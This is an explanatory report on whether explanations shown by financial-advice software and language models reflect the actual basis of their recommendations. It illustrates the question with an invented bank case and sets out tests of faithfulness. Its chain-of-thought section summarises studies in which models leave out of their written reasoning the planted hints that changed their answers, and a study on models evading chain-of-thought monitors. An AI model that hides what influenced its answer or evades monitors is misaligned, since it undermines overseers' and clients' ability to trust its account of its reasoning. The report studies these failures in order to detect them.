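Here xᵢ is the client's value for input i, and x′ᵢ is the value in the changed case. Barocas and colleagues object that scales based on past data are somewhat arbitrary. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. A bank has the same difficulty deciding whether a slightly better rating is a smaller change than a slightly smaller holding.

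If several changes are about equally small, someone has to choose which to display. Barocas and colleagues warn that the decision maker could use this choice for its own benefit. For example, a bank that earns fees when clients trade would have a reason to prefer the explanation that leads to a sale. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several counterfactuals in many cases, which would reduce this risk. The screen in the invented alert has room for both.

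*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the smallest change. The researchers showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two changes, either of which would have led to approval. The workers chose the change with the smaller distance in 63.81% of cases. The researchers had picked only pairs for which this distance disagreed with a second measure built from their guesses about how hard each change would be, so the figure may not apply to counterfactuals in general.

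The participants disagreed with those guesses and with each other. One would rather move from a private employer to a government one than borrow less. In a further study with 41 participants, the researchers developed a model that first rules out changes too large for a particular person and then weights the others by how difficult that person finds them. It predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. The participants imagined themselves as borrowers, not as managers advising clients, but a manager may well know which changes her client would consider, and the software probably lacks that information.

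A client who acts on a counterfactual may find that the model has changed in the meantime. A model can also respond unevenly, so that a somewhat larger change than the one on the screen brings the alert back. The invented alert doesn't behave this way, but a learned score might.

### When a limit decides the advice

An optimiser recommends an amount, and often the reason for the amount is a limit. Suppose the invented client's bank also uses an optimiser to divide some of her money between an equity fund and cash. It chooses the share w in the fund that maximises

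μw − (γ/2)σ²w²

Here μ is the return above cash that the bank expects from the fund, σ is the fund's volatility, and γ is the client's risk aversion. The first term increases with expected return, and the second is a penalty for risk that grows with the square of the share.

Suppose μ is 5%, σ is 20% and γ is 2. The objective increases with w as long as its slope, μ − γσ²w, is positive. The slope reaches zero at w = 0.05 / (2 × 0.04) = 62.5%, which would be the ideal share without a limit. But the client's file limits equities to 40%, where the objective is still rising, so the optimiser stops there and the limit is said to bind.

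The slope at 40% is 0.05 − 0.032 = 0.018. This is the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. Raising the limit by one percentage point would add about 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the objective. This rate applies only near the limit, because the slope falls as the share grows. Removing the limit would let the share grow by 22.5 percentage points and add about 20 basis points to the objective. A manager who multiplied 1.8 by 22.5 would overestimate the gain as about 40 basis points.

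| Change | Recommended share in equities |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Forecast rises from 5% to 8% | 40% |
| Forecast falls to 3.2% | 40% |
| Forecast falls to 2.4% | 30% |
| Limit rises to 50% | 50% |
| No limit | 62.5% |

The faithful answer to "why 40%?" is the client's limit, because the equity forecast could fall to 3.2% or rise by any amount without changing the advice. A dashboard might instead give the reason as "we have a positive view of equities", which is true but only explains why the system doesn't recommend 30%.

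If the manager thinks the market view produced the number, she may spend her time checking the forecast. Knowing that the limit produced it lets her check whether the limit is right for this client, which she is better placed to judge than the forecast. The limit may be out of date, or come from a risk profile that the bank estimated without asking the client.

A positive shadow price is not a reason to raise the limit, because it measures the improvement in the bank's formula, which may leave out what the limit is meant to protect, such as money the client needs next year. The limit and the risk aversion may also be conflicting records of her attitude to risk. Without a limit, a 40% share would be ideal for a client with a γ of 3.125, so either she is more cautious than the formula assumes or the limit is too strict. The manager would have to talk to her to find out which.

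Investment specialists already use shadow prices to study limits. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) calculates them for a limit on tracking error, which is how far a portfolio's returns stray from a benchmark's. One version rises when markets are under stress, while another, tied to return per unit of risk, does not. A dashboard that displays a shadow price would therefore have to specify what it measures. *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation* (2014) uses closely related quantities to work out how much each signal, such as value or momentum, contributes to the trades in a portfolio with limits. This method could help explain trades shaped by both the market view and the limits.

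### Research on explaining optimisers

Most real portfolios have too many holdings and limits for anyone to find the reason for a recommendation by looking at one slope. Researchers have adapted counterfactual explanations for this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) describes a search for the smallest change in the optimiser's parameters that would have produced the kind of solution the user expected instead.

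Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) studied the question for linear problems in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*. One of their examples is the optimiser the World Food Programme uses to select the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs. A supplier whose product is not selected would want to know how much she would have to cut her price for it to be included.

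An optimiser may have several equally good solutions. A "weak" counterfactual makes the desired solution one of the best, while a "strong" one ensures that every best solution has the desired property. For example, 5 more risk-reduction points would bring Fund E level with Fund B at 70, but the software might still list Fund B first. With 6 more, Fund E would certainly rank first. Both kinds appear impractical to compute for large problems. A "relative" counterfactual, which only requires a solution with the desired property to meet a set target for the objective, takes about as long to find as the original solution.

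The explanation also depends on which parameters it may change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) distinguishes between changing the objective, changing the limits and changing both. If the manager asks why the invented client doesn't have 50% in equities, changing the limit gives an answer, but no change to the forecast does. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) show in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* that counterfactuals can also fail to exist for systems that combine a learned prediction with an optimiser. Telling the manager that no forecast would lead to 50% would itself be a useful explanation, because it rules out the market view as the obstacle.

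Another approach is to impose the alternative and report how the objective changes. If the invented bank forced the equity share down to 30%, the objective would fall from 1.36% to 1.14%. If it ignored the limit and forced the share up to 50%, the objective would rise to 1.50%, which confirms that the limit, not the formula, prevents a larger share. Kurtz and colleagues note that such what-if calculations are generally much easier than counterfactuals, and recommend using both.

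Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), a team from J.P. Morgan's AI research group and two Israeli universities, tested this approach in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. They deliberately gave 207 computer science students unfavourable results in problems such as sharing storage space or seating wedding guests. Some students then saw how a solution they would have preferred would affect everyone else. Others saw only the message "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

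In the storage problem, average satisfaction was 1.52 out of 5 before any explanation, 2.77 among students who then saw the full comparison, and 1.58 among those who saw the apology. The desire to complain was 4.32 beforehand, 2.97 after the full comparison and 4.11 after the apology. A second study, with 40 students or graduates, compared these explanations with counterfactuals. The full comparison reduced the desire to complain by more than the counterfactuals did in the storage problem, and by about the same amount in the seating problem.

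These results show that people find a bad outcome easier to accept when they can see the trade-off behind it. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a bad solution. A manager is supposed to object when the advice is wrong, so a dashboard explanation that makes her less inclined to complain isn't necessarily a good one.

### "Clients like this one hold it"

A system that bases its recommendations on comparable clients can give those clients' holdings as its reason for recommending a fund. For a nearest-neighbours method this reason is faithful, because the method chose the fund from those holdings. What the reason shows about the fund depends on how the software measures similarity between clients.

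A common measure is the cosine. The software describes each client with a list of numbers, such as the amount she holds in each type of asset, and calculates

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two clients' numbers pair by pair and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of size. A client with €60,000 in bonds and €40,000 in shares therefore has the maximum similarity of 1 to a client with €6 million in bonds and €4 million in shares. They hold the same mix, but the same percentage loss could be much harder for one of them to bear.

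*Parameterized Explanations for Investor / Company Matching* (Kaur, Brugere and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate system from J.P. Morgan, which matches investors with startup companies rather than bank clients with funds. To score an investor for a company, the software finds the previous investor in that company who is most similar to her, based on patterns in past investments as well as funding style, preferred industries and location. It also finds the company in her portfolio that most resembles the new one, and usually averages the two similarity scores.

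A template turns these results into sentences that name the similar previous investor, give the similarity score and attribute the similarity to "industry focus preferences". The names and scores come directly from the matching calculation, but the attribution is incomplete because the similarity score also depends on location, funding style and past investments. When the similarity between investors is below a threshold, the software leaves it out of the final score, yet the template would still present it as a reason under the procedure Kaur and colleagues describe.

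Experts reviewed 25 recommended investors for each of four companies. They judged 65 of the 100 matches relevant and gave the other 35 low ratings. In the published examples of low ratings, they objected that the company didn't fit the investor's industry focus. They accepted all 35 matches after reading the explanations.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that the low ratings reflected the limits of human knowledge. That is possible, since an expert may not have known about a relevant past investment. But the explanations also included a confident statement about industry focus that addressed the experts' objection, and the researchers report no later investments or other outcomes that could show who was right. The result is good evidence that the explanations were plausible, but it only weakly supports the quality of the matches.

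"Clients like this one hold it" leaves out much of what a manager would need, including how many comparable clients chose not to buy the fund and how many bought it and sold it again. Knowing that 30 of the client's 100 nearest neighbours own a fund adds nothing if 30% of all the bank's clients own it. The neighbours may also own the fund because the bank recommended it to them, in which case the system is partly repeating its own earlier advice.

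*Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) mentions two related difficulties but doesn't test them. Data that doesn't represent all customers can lead to unfair recommendations, and systems work less well for customers they have little data on. For example, a client who has made two trades in five years can be matched only very loosely with comparable clients.

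Even if similarity is measured perfectly, a fund's popularity among comparable clients doesn't show that it suits this client. Those clients may have savings elsewhere, or may have made a mistake. The manager needs facts about the client herself to conclude that the fund suits her.

### Using a model that people can read

All these explanations are for systems that need a separate explanation. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that organisations making important decisions should instead use models whose workings people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or simple point scores.

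She argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. This is a strong objection to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can describe the effect of one change exactly, although they reveal little about the rest of the model.

Her other main argument is that opaque models often bring no benefit. She reports that simple models are frequently as accurate as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful inputs. Part of her evidence comes from a 2018 competition on home-equity credit organised by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Her team entered an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried.

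Predicting returns is different from predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and there is evidence that more complex models do better at it. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared methods for forecasting the monthly returns of American shares. Neural networks and tree-based models did better than linear ones, which they attributed to interactions between inputs that linear models miss. Even the best model explained less than half a percent of the variation in monthly returns, but differences of this size can still be valuable to an investor. Outside finance, Forel and colleagues mention an interpretable method for operations decisions that performs slightly worse than random forests, and they prefer to keep the random forest and explain it with counterfactuals.

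The optimiser's objective fits on one line, but with 30 funds and a dozen limits, nobody could work out from it why a particular fund received 4%. Kurtz and colleagues describe a proposal by Goerigk and Hartisch that avoids this problem by using a small decision tree to assign each new case to one of a few solutions prepared in advance. A bank could do something similar with a handful of standard portfolios. Managers would find the advice easy to understand, but some clients would get a portfolio that fits them less well.

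The case for interpretable models therefore seems strongest for steps like alerts, where there are few inputs and flexibility matters little. The invented alert score reaches 50 if and only if the bond is both downgraded and over-concentrated. The bank could therefore replace the formula, the bars and the counterfactuals with one rule: "alert the manager if a downgraded bond makes up too large a share of the portfolio." This rule would give the same alerts and make it clear that volatility never affects whether the manager gets one.

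The bank would still have to put the rule on the screen. Fund B's replacement score is just as easy to read, but the displayed reason covers only one part of it.

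## Written rationales from templates and language models

A written rationale is a reason in words that comes from a template or a language model, such as "Fund B lowers this client's risk" on the invented bank's screen. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A manager can relay a sentence to a client more easily than a bar chart, but can tell little from good wording about where the reason came from.

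### Four ways to produce the sentence

The simplest way to produce a written rationale is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that the software fills with values from the model. The bank could also calculate a feature attribution and have a language model describe it in prose. A third option is to give a language model only the recommendation, the client's file and the fund's fact sheet, and ask for a reason that fits them. Finally, the bank could replace its scoring formula with a language model that both chooses the fund and explains the choice.

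The table gives two invented sentences for each. In the last case, suppose the language model receives both funds' risk-reduction and acceptance points but no rule for combining them.

| Source of the text | Sentence on the screen | Do the system's data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "Fund B scores 70: 40 for risk reduction and 30 for likely acceptance." | Yes |
| Template | "Fund E scores 65: 50 for risk reduction and 15 for likely acceptance." | Yes |
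| Language model given the bars | "Most of Fund B's score comes from lowering risk." | Yes |
| Language model given the bars | "It should hold up well if credit markets weaken." | No, the score contains no such forecast |
| Language model without the scores | "Switching would make the client less dependent on one downgraded bond." | Yes, but this is equally true of Fund E |
| Language model without the scores | "The system chose Fund B because it lowers her risk the most." | No, Fund E lowers it more |
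| Language model that chooses the fund | "Fund E would lower her risk more, but she is less likely to accept it." | Yes |
| Language model that chooses the fund | "That is why Fund B is the better choice." | Unknown, because no score records how the model weighed the two |

A template can be faithful to any value the system calculates, but its designer decides which values to use. A template that names the part of the score with the most points would give risk reduction as the reason for Fund B, which is what the invented manager sees. One that names Fund B's largest advantage over the runner-up would give acceptance instead. The fixed wording can also be wrong for some cases. J.P. Morgan's system for matching investors with startups used a template that attributed similarity to industry focus, even though other factors also counted.

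A language model's description of a SHAP bar chart can't be more faithful to the investment model than the chart is, and it adopts the chart's baseline. It can also misreport the chart. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes checking such texts by extracting the rank, direction and size they give to each input and comparing these with the SHAP values. A remark about credit markets would need a separate check because the chart has no bar for it.

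In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues reported that over 90% of the general audience they surveyed found stories generated from SHAP values convincing. This is evidence that the stories were plausible, but people might have found wrong stories nearly as convincing.

A language model that isn't given the scores behind a recommendation can write a rationale that accurately reflects the client's file and the fund's fact sheet, but it can match the system's actual basis only by luck. The rationale may still help the manager understand why the fund would be good for this client, but presenting it on the dashboard as the reason for the system's choice is a problem.

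When the language model makes the choice itself, the choice comes from a calculation inside the model involving billions of numbers. The bank has no separate score to compare with the explanation, but it often has a long text that the model wrote before answering.

### Why a chain of thought can leave out the cause

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Many products keep these steps in a separate thinking area and give the user a shorter answer.

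A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model's answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. The model generates each word from everything that came before it, including the original question, so something in the question can affect the answer directly without being mentioned in the steps between. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because it usually rewards good answers rather than accurate accounts of what influenced them.

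For example, a relationship manager might type "I was leaning towards Fund B" before asking for a recommendation. The model could choose Fund B because of that remark and then write three sensible sentences about diversification. She could not tell from those sentences that her own opinion had influenced the recommendation.

Researchers test for this by asking a question with and without a planted hint, then looking at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint in those cases, it has left out something that affected the answer.

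*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention the cues that influence their answers. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. These cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that matched the cue, and only one mentioned it.

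Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two models that had. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a manager shouldn't assume that a longer explanation is more candid.

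These percentages cover only answers that a hint had changed. They don't mean that three quarters of Claude's explanations were unfaithful, because most questions outside a laboratory contain no planted hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 newer or smaller reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 for comparison. The 498 questions came from two standard exams, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' chains of thought acknowledged a hint's influence at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and training method predicted this rate better than the model's size did.

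The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone else's opinion, which resemble the manager's remark about Fund B, and 35.5% for hints that gave the model an earlier answer to be consistent with. A manager who asks for a recommendation a second time in the same conversation might create a similar situation.

Young also searched the models' thinking texts and final answers for keywords about the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hints' influence and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a dashboard that displays only the final answer would usually omit any mention of the hints.

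The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on judging whether a text acknowledges a hint. In an earlier test, Young applied three methods of judging this to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so a bank can't assume that the rates apply to the model it buys.

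A language model's written rationale may be least likely to mention the influences that helped it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its text mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same held for investments, a rationale would seldom mention that a manager's own good idea had influenced the recommendation, and she might take the model's agreement as independent support for that idea.

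Without planted hints, the failures seem much rarer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models to compare two things in both orders, such as "is X bigger than Y?" and "is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument couldn't have been the real reason. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, the same model that mentioned hints 25% of the time. The method catches only false reasons that lead to contradictions, so it probably misses others. A bank could easily run the same test by asking whether Fund B is better than Fund E and then whether Fund E is better than Fund B.

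### Tasks that need the written steps

If a hint gives away the answer, the model can pick that answer without writing anything about why. But if the model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the text has to contain at least part of the real calculation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It replaced the simple hints with ones that took several steps of reasoning to use. When a hint was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning, the chain of thought almost always showed the model working it out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). On tasks that required written reasoning, models could hide what they were doing only with considerable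 help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's chain of thought and measures whether the text that follows changes. If the model continues as though the error weren't there, the steps were decorative. The study finds such cases and links the steps' importance to the difficulty of the task.

Choosing between the invented funds is easy. A model only has to weigh 40 and 30 against 50 and 15, which it can do without writing anything, so its explanation could well have played no part in the choice. Working out the tax on selling a bond that the client bought in six instalments is harder, so the written steps would probably show how the model got its figure.

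However, a recommendation often contains both kinds of task. The model may write out the tax calculation correctly and then recommend Fund B for a reason that the text omits. A manager who sees the accurate working might reasonably but wrongly trust the conclusion as much as the calculation.

A bank can make the calculations in a rationale more reliable by having the language model write a small program and running it to get the answer, so that the program is the actual basis for the figure. Lyu and colleagues developed this approach under the name Faithful CoT. Young notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols. Deciding whether a nervous client should hold more equities takes that kind of reasoning.

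### Preferences that come with the model

In the hint experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced the answer because they had planted the hint. A language model can also have preferences from its training that nobody at the bank chose or knows about.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Your AI, Not Your View*. They gave language models equally strong arguments for buying and selling a company's shares and recorded each decision. Because the arguments were balanced, a consistent tendency across many companies had to come from the model. Most models preferred technology companies, large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent price movements, although the pattern varied between models. When the researchers added evidence against a model's first choice, the model often kept to it even as the opposing evidence grew.

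In *Biased Echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) studied whole portfolios. In four studies, advice from language models increased all five risks they measured, including high fees, concentration in certain countries and sectors, and the tendency to follow recent trends. Attempts to correct the biases only partly worked. The paper concerns private investors asking for advice, so it can't show how the models would behave at a bank that restricts the list of products.

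One of these studies found contrarian preferences and the other found trend-chasing, but the results may be compatible because the studies tested different tasks. A model may choose the contrarian argument when given both sides and still name last year's popular shares when asked for a portfolio. A bank would therefore have to test a model on the task it intends to use it for.

In the balanced test, a rationale could quote the arguments for buying accurately and still omit the preference that decided the recommendation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models omit such influences. The researchers changed one feature at a time in job, loan and university applications, and looked for features that shifted the models' decisions without appearing as a justification in the chain of thought. They found several, such as how formally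 the applicant wrote. Lending is the closest of these tasks to investment advice, but it isn't the same.

Suppose Fund B held large technology companies and Fund E held small industrial ones. A language model might choose Fund B partly because of the companies it held, but give the client's likely acceptance as the reason. That explanation would be plausible and consistent with the points the model received. The preference would be detectable only by comparing many recommendations, which the bank should do rather than the manager.

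### Wrong figures and missing facts

A rationale can also contain factual errors. Language models sometimes invent a figure, take one from the wrong year, or miscalculate from correct data. These errors are a separate problem from unfaithfulness and are easier to measure.

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions about the public filings of listed companies. GPT-4-Turbo, searching a shared collection of filings, answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of 150 questions. When the researchers gave it the relevant pages, it got 85% right. Most of the failures therefore happened because the model didn't find the right passage, and a bank should get considerably better results by supplying exact values from its own database than by letting the model search.

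*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard and colleagues, 2025) tested models with access to search tools on 537 questions written by financial experts, ranging from simple look-ups to financial modelling. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Models have improved since then, so this figure doesn't describe current products, and the test didn't involve commentary on a client's portfolio. Anthropic's *Claude for financial services* page quotes customers who found its newer model, Claude Fable 5, clearly better at finance, but it gives no error rate that a bank could use in place of the benchmark result.

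Omissions are harder to count, because someone first has to decide what the text should have contained. "Fund B lowers this client's risk" would pass any check against the database, even though it leaves out relevant information. Young's comparison of thinking texts and final answers is a rare measurement of such omissions, though it uses exam questions.

A longer rationale isn't necessarily a better one. Spear's, a magazine about private wealth, gave several language models the case of a 35-year-old technology founder planning a £100 million exit and had three experienced wealth advisers judge the answers. The advisers were impressed by how comprehensive the answers were, but Nathan Valbonesi of Weatherbys, a British private bank, compared them to a shotgun, "giving a bit of everything without depth", and thought they could overload clients and advisers. He also said that AI can't explain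 why someone would take a certain approach. Three advisers and one case are too few to generalise from, but his complaint fits a common problem with generated rationales, which is that a manager who reads a list of ten considerations still doesn't know which of them decided the recommendation.

The safest design for figures is probably a mixture of template and language model. The software can insert the scores, prices and dates from the database and leave the language model to write only the connecting words. This prevents most invented numbers, but the model can still add a causal claim that has no support.

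### What current adviser tools provide

Several companies now sell language models to wealth managers. On 14 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors, which connects its chatbot to software and data from firms such as BlackRock, Charles Schwab and Addepar. The product is meant to help advisers prepare for meetings, review portfolios and handle follow-up work (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*). Anthropic announced more partners six weeks later (Rogers, 2026, *Anthropic extends reach into advisory industry with slew of new partners*).

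Anthropic says Claude can link figures and claims to the source data and documents, so staff can verify them before acting. It also says the version for advisers has review steps and an audit trail for tasks including portfolio reviews and proposals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Targets Financial Advisors With New Claude Tool* adds that the tool requires permission before taking any action, keeps detailed logs, and checks text for clients against the US securities regulator's marketing rule.

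These features mainly address the errors described in the previous section. A link lets the manager check Fund B's stated fee, but it can't show whether the fee affected the choice of Fund B. A log may record that the model opened both fact sheets, but not how much each one affected the recommendation.

Asianet Newsable reports that executives from Anthropic and BlackRock said the tool doesn't give direct investment advice and leaves portfolio decisions to professionals. Anthropic's examples of uses for its *Wealth Management* plugin are somewhat broader. One sample request is to draft a proposal for moving from a 60/40 portfolio (usually 60% shares and 40% bonds) to one with more alternative investments. The adviser has already decided on the move, and the model writes the case for it. The proposal may therefore give the client a different reason from the one behind the adviser's decision.

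Another set of instructions, Anthropic's *Portfolio Rebalance*, has the model compare a portfolio with its target allocation and recommend trades, taking account of tax and transaction costs. Here the language model is much closer to making the recommendation itself. The executives' statement can still be accurate if "direct" means advice given straight to a client, but for a relationship manager, a list of recommended trades is a recommendation, whoever makes the final decision.

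How the model produces those trades determines how faithfully they can be explained. If it runs a program to calculate how far each holding is from its target, the program's output can support the stated reasons for a proposed sale. If the model itself chooses among possible replacements, the bank must again rely on the model's own explanation of its choice.

The makers' main safeguard is human review. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* reports that users of Anthropic's earlier software for financial firms keep the authority to approve work before it reaches a client. Anthropic's *wealth management investment proposal* instructions require the compliance department to review a proposal before the adviser presents it to a prospective client. Other companies describe a similar division of work. Savvy Wealth, an American firm, has a tool that lets advisers compare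 scenarios such as retiring at 62 or 65. Its founder told The Daily Upside, in *The AI Chatbots Are Coming for Wealth Management*, that the software does the modelling and the adviser "decides what goes to the client".

A reviewer can catch a wrong fee, a missing risk warning or a fund that doesn't suit the client. An unfaithful reason may still be true, so she can't detect it just by reading it. She would need the scores, the rejected alternatives, or the results of tests with changed inputs.

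The relationship manager would also need to know what the model had read. Anthropic offers a connection to Zocks, a service that records advisers' conversations with clients, so that Claude can search transcripts of past meetings for goals and concerns. This could make proposals more personal. But a passing remark from a meeting two years ago could also sway the model towards Fund B, much as a hint planted in an exam question can sway the answer, and the rationale might never mention the remark.

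## Testing whether the displayed reason is the actual basis

Neither a manager nor an expert can tell whether a displayed reason is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. Readers can only judge plausibility, so a bank that asks managers to rate the reasons on their screens learns only how convincing those reasons are.

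An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful, that is, without showing the actual basis for the system's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions if they distrusted answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighted text played no part in any answer. To test faithfulness, a bank has to run the system under changed conditions and check whether it behaves as the displayed reason implies.

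### Five tests of one sentence

The table shows five tests applied to the sentence "Fund B lowers this client's risk" on the invented screen. The assumption is that the screen's template names whichever part of the replacement score has the most points.

| Test | What the bank needs | Procedure | Result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the named input | A ranking it can rerun | Set both funds' risk-reduction points to zero | Fund B still wins, 30 to 15 | Inputs that can replace each other |
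| Alter an unnamed input | A full list of inputs | Set both funds' acceptance points to zero | Fund E wins, 50 to 40 | Inputs missing from the list |
| Randomise the model | Access to the model's weights | Draw new weights, such as 0.5 for risk reduction and 2 for acceptance | Fund B wins, 80 to 55, and the screen now names acceptance | Reasons that follow the model but answer the wrong question |
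| Repeat on a near-identical client | Pairs of similar clients | Lower Fund B's acceptance points from 30 to 24 | Fund E wins, 65 to 64, and the screen gives the same reason | Vague reasons, which seldom change |
| Ask people to predict | Managers and new cases | Show managers the reason and ask which fund the system will choose next | Managers who expect the fund that lowers risk most get cases like this one wrong | Cases in which a wrong reason gives the right prediction |

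Fund E ranks first when acceptance no longer counts, so acceptance decided the choice of Fund B, and the screen doesn't show this. The displayed reason explains the sale, because a fund that lowers risk is a sensible replacement for a downgraded bond. But it is equally true of both funds, so it doesn't explain the choice of Fund B over Fund E.

Someone could defend the screen with a different test that removes the risk-reduction points from Fund B alone. Fund E would then win by 65 to 30, so risk reduction mattered in the sense that Fund B would have lost without it. This explains why the system prefers Fund B to an otherwise identical fund with no effect on risk, but not why it prefers Fund B to Fund E, which is the choice the manager faces.

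Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts are to be expected. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and checking an explanation's accuracy requires knowing what it claims. "Fund B lowers this client's risk" could mean that Fund B is safer than the bond, which is true. It could also mean that Fund B lowers risk more than the alternatives do, or that risk reduction decided the ranking, and both are false. The bank therefore has to decide how managers will interpret the sentence before it chooses a test.

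### Removing and altering inputs

Shanklin and colleagues compare several ways to score a removal test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the software removes the named inputs. Sufficiency is the fall when it keeps only the named inputs, so a small fall supports the explanation. The two measures can rank explanations differently.

In one of their examples, about a refused loan, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 regardless of the other inputs. Removing the short history lowers the score by 4 and removing the missed payments lowers it by 3, so an explanation that names the history scores higher on comprehensiveness. When each is kept alone, the missed payments still add 3 and the short history adds nothing, so an explanation that names the missed payments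 scores higher on sufficiency.

For bar charts, a common measure is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the average squared difference between the change in score that the bars predict and the actual change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The invented alert score of 60 has Shapley bars of 30 for the downgrade, 20 for concentration and 10 for volatility. The corresponding LIME bars are about 40, 30 and 10. The table compares the two charts' predictions with the results of removing conditions and rerunning the bank's model.

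| Conditions removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by Shapley bars | Fall predicted by LIME bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Concentration | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Volatility | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Downgrade and concentration | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 80 |

A bank that removed one condition at a time would find LIME perfectly faithful and the Shapley chart wrong about two of the three conditions. It would find the opposite if it removed the downgrade and the concentration together. It therefore makes sense to test the changes that managers consider in practice. Selling part of a bond holding affects only the concentration, so the LIME bars are better for judging that sale.

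Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose an alert appears if either of two agencies downgrades a bond, and both have done so. The alert remains when the bank removes just one downgrade, so neither seems to matter. The bank can remove inputs in pairs, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more inputs are removed together.

The value that replaces a removed input can also affect the test result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier research in which the ranking of six attribution methods on removal tests changed with the replacement value. Unusual values can also create unrealistic cases, as they do in interventional SHAP. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026), a paper on medical images, therefore treats such scores as complementary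 evidence, not a definitive measure. The choice between the invented funds avoids this problem because Fund E leads by 10 whenever both funds have the same number of acceptance points.

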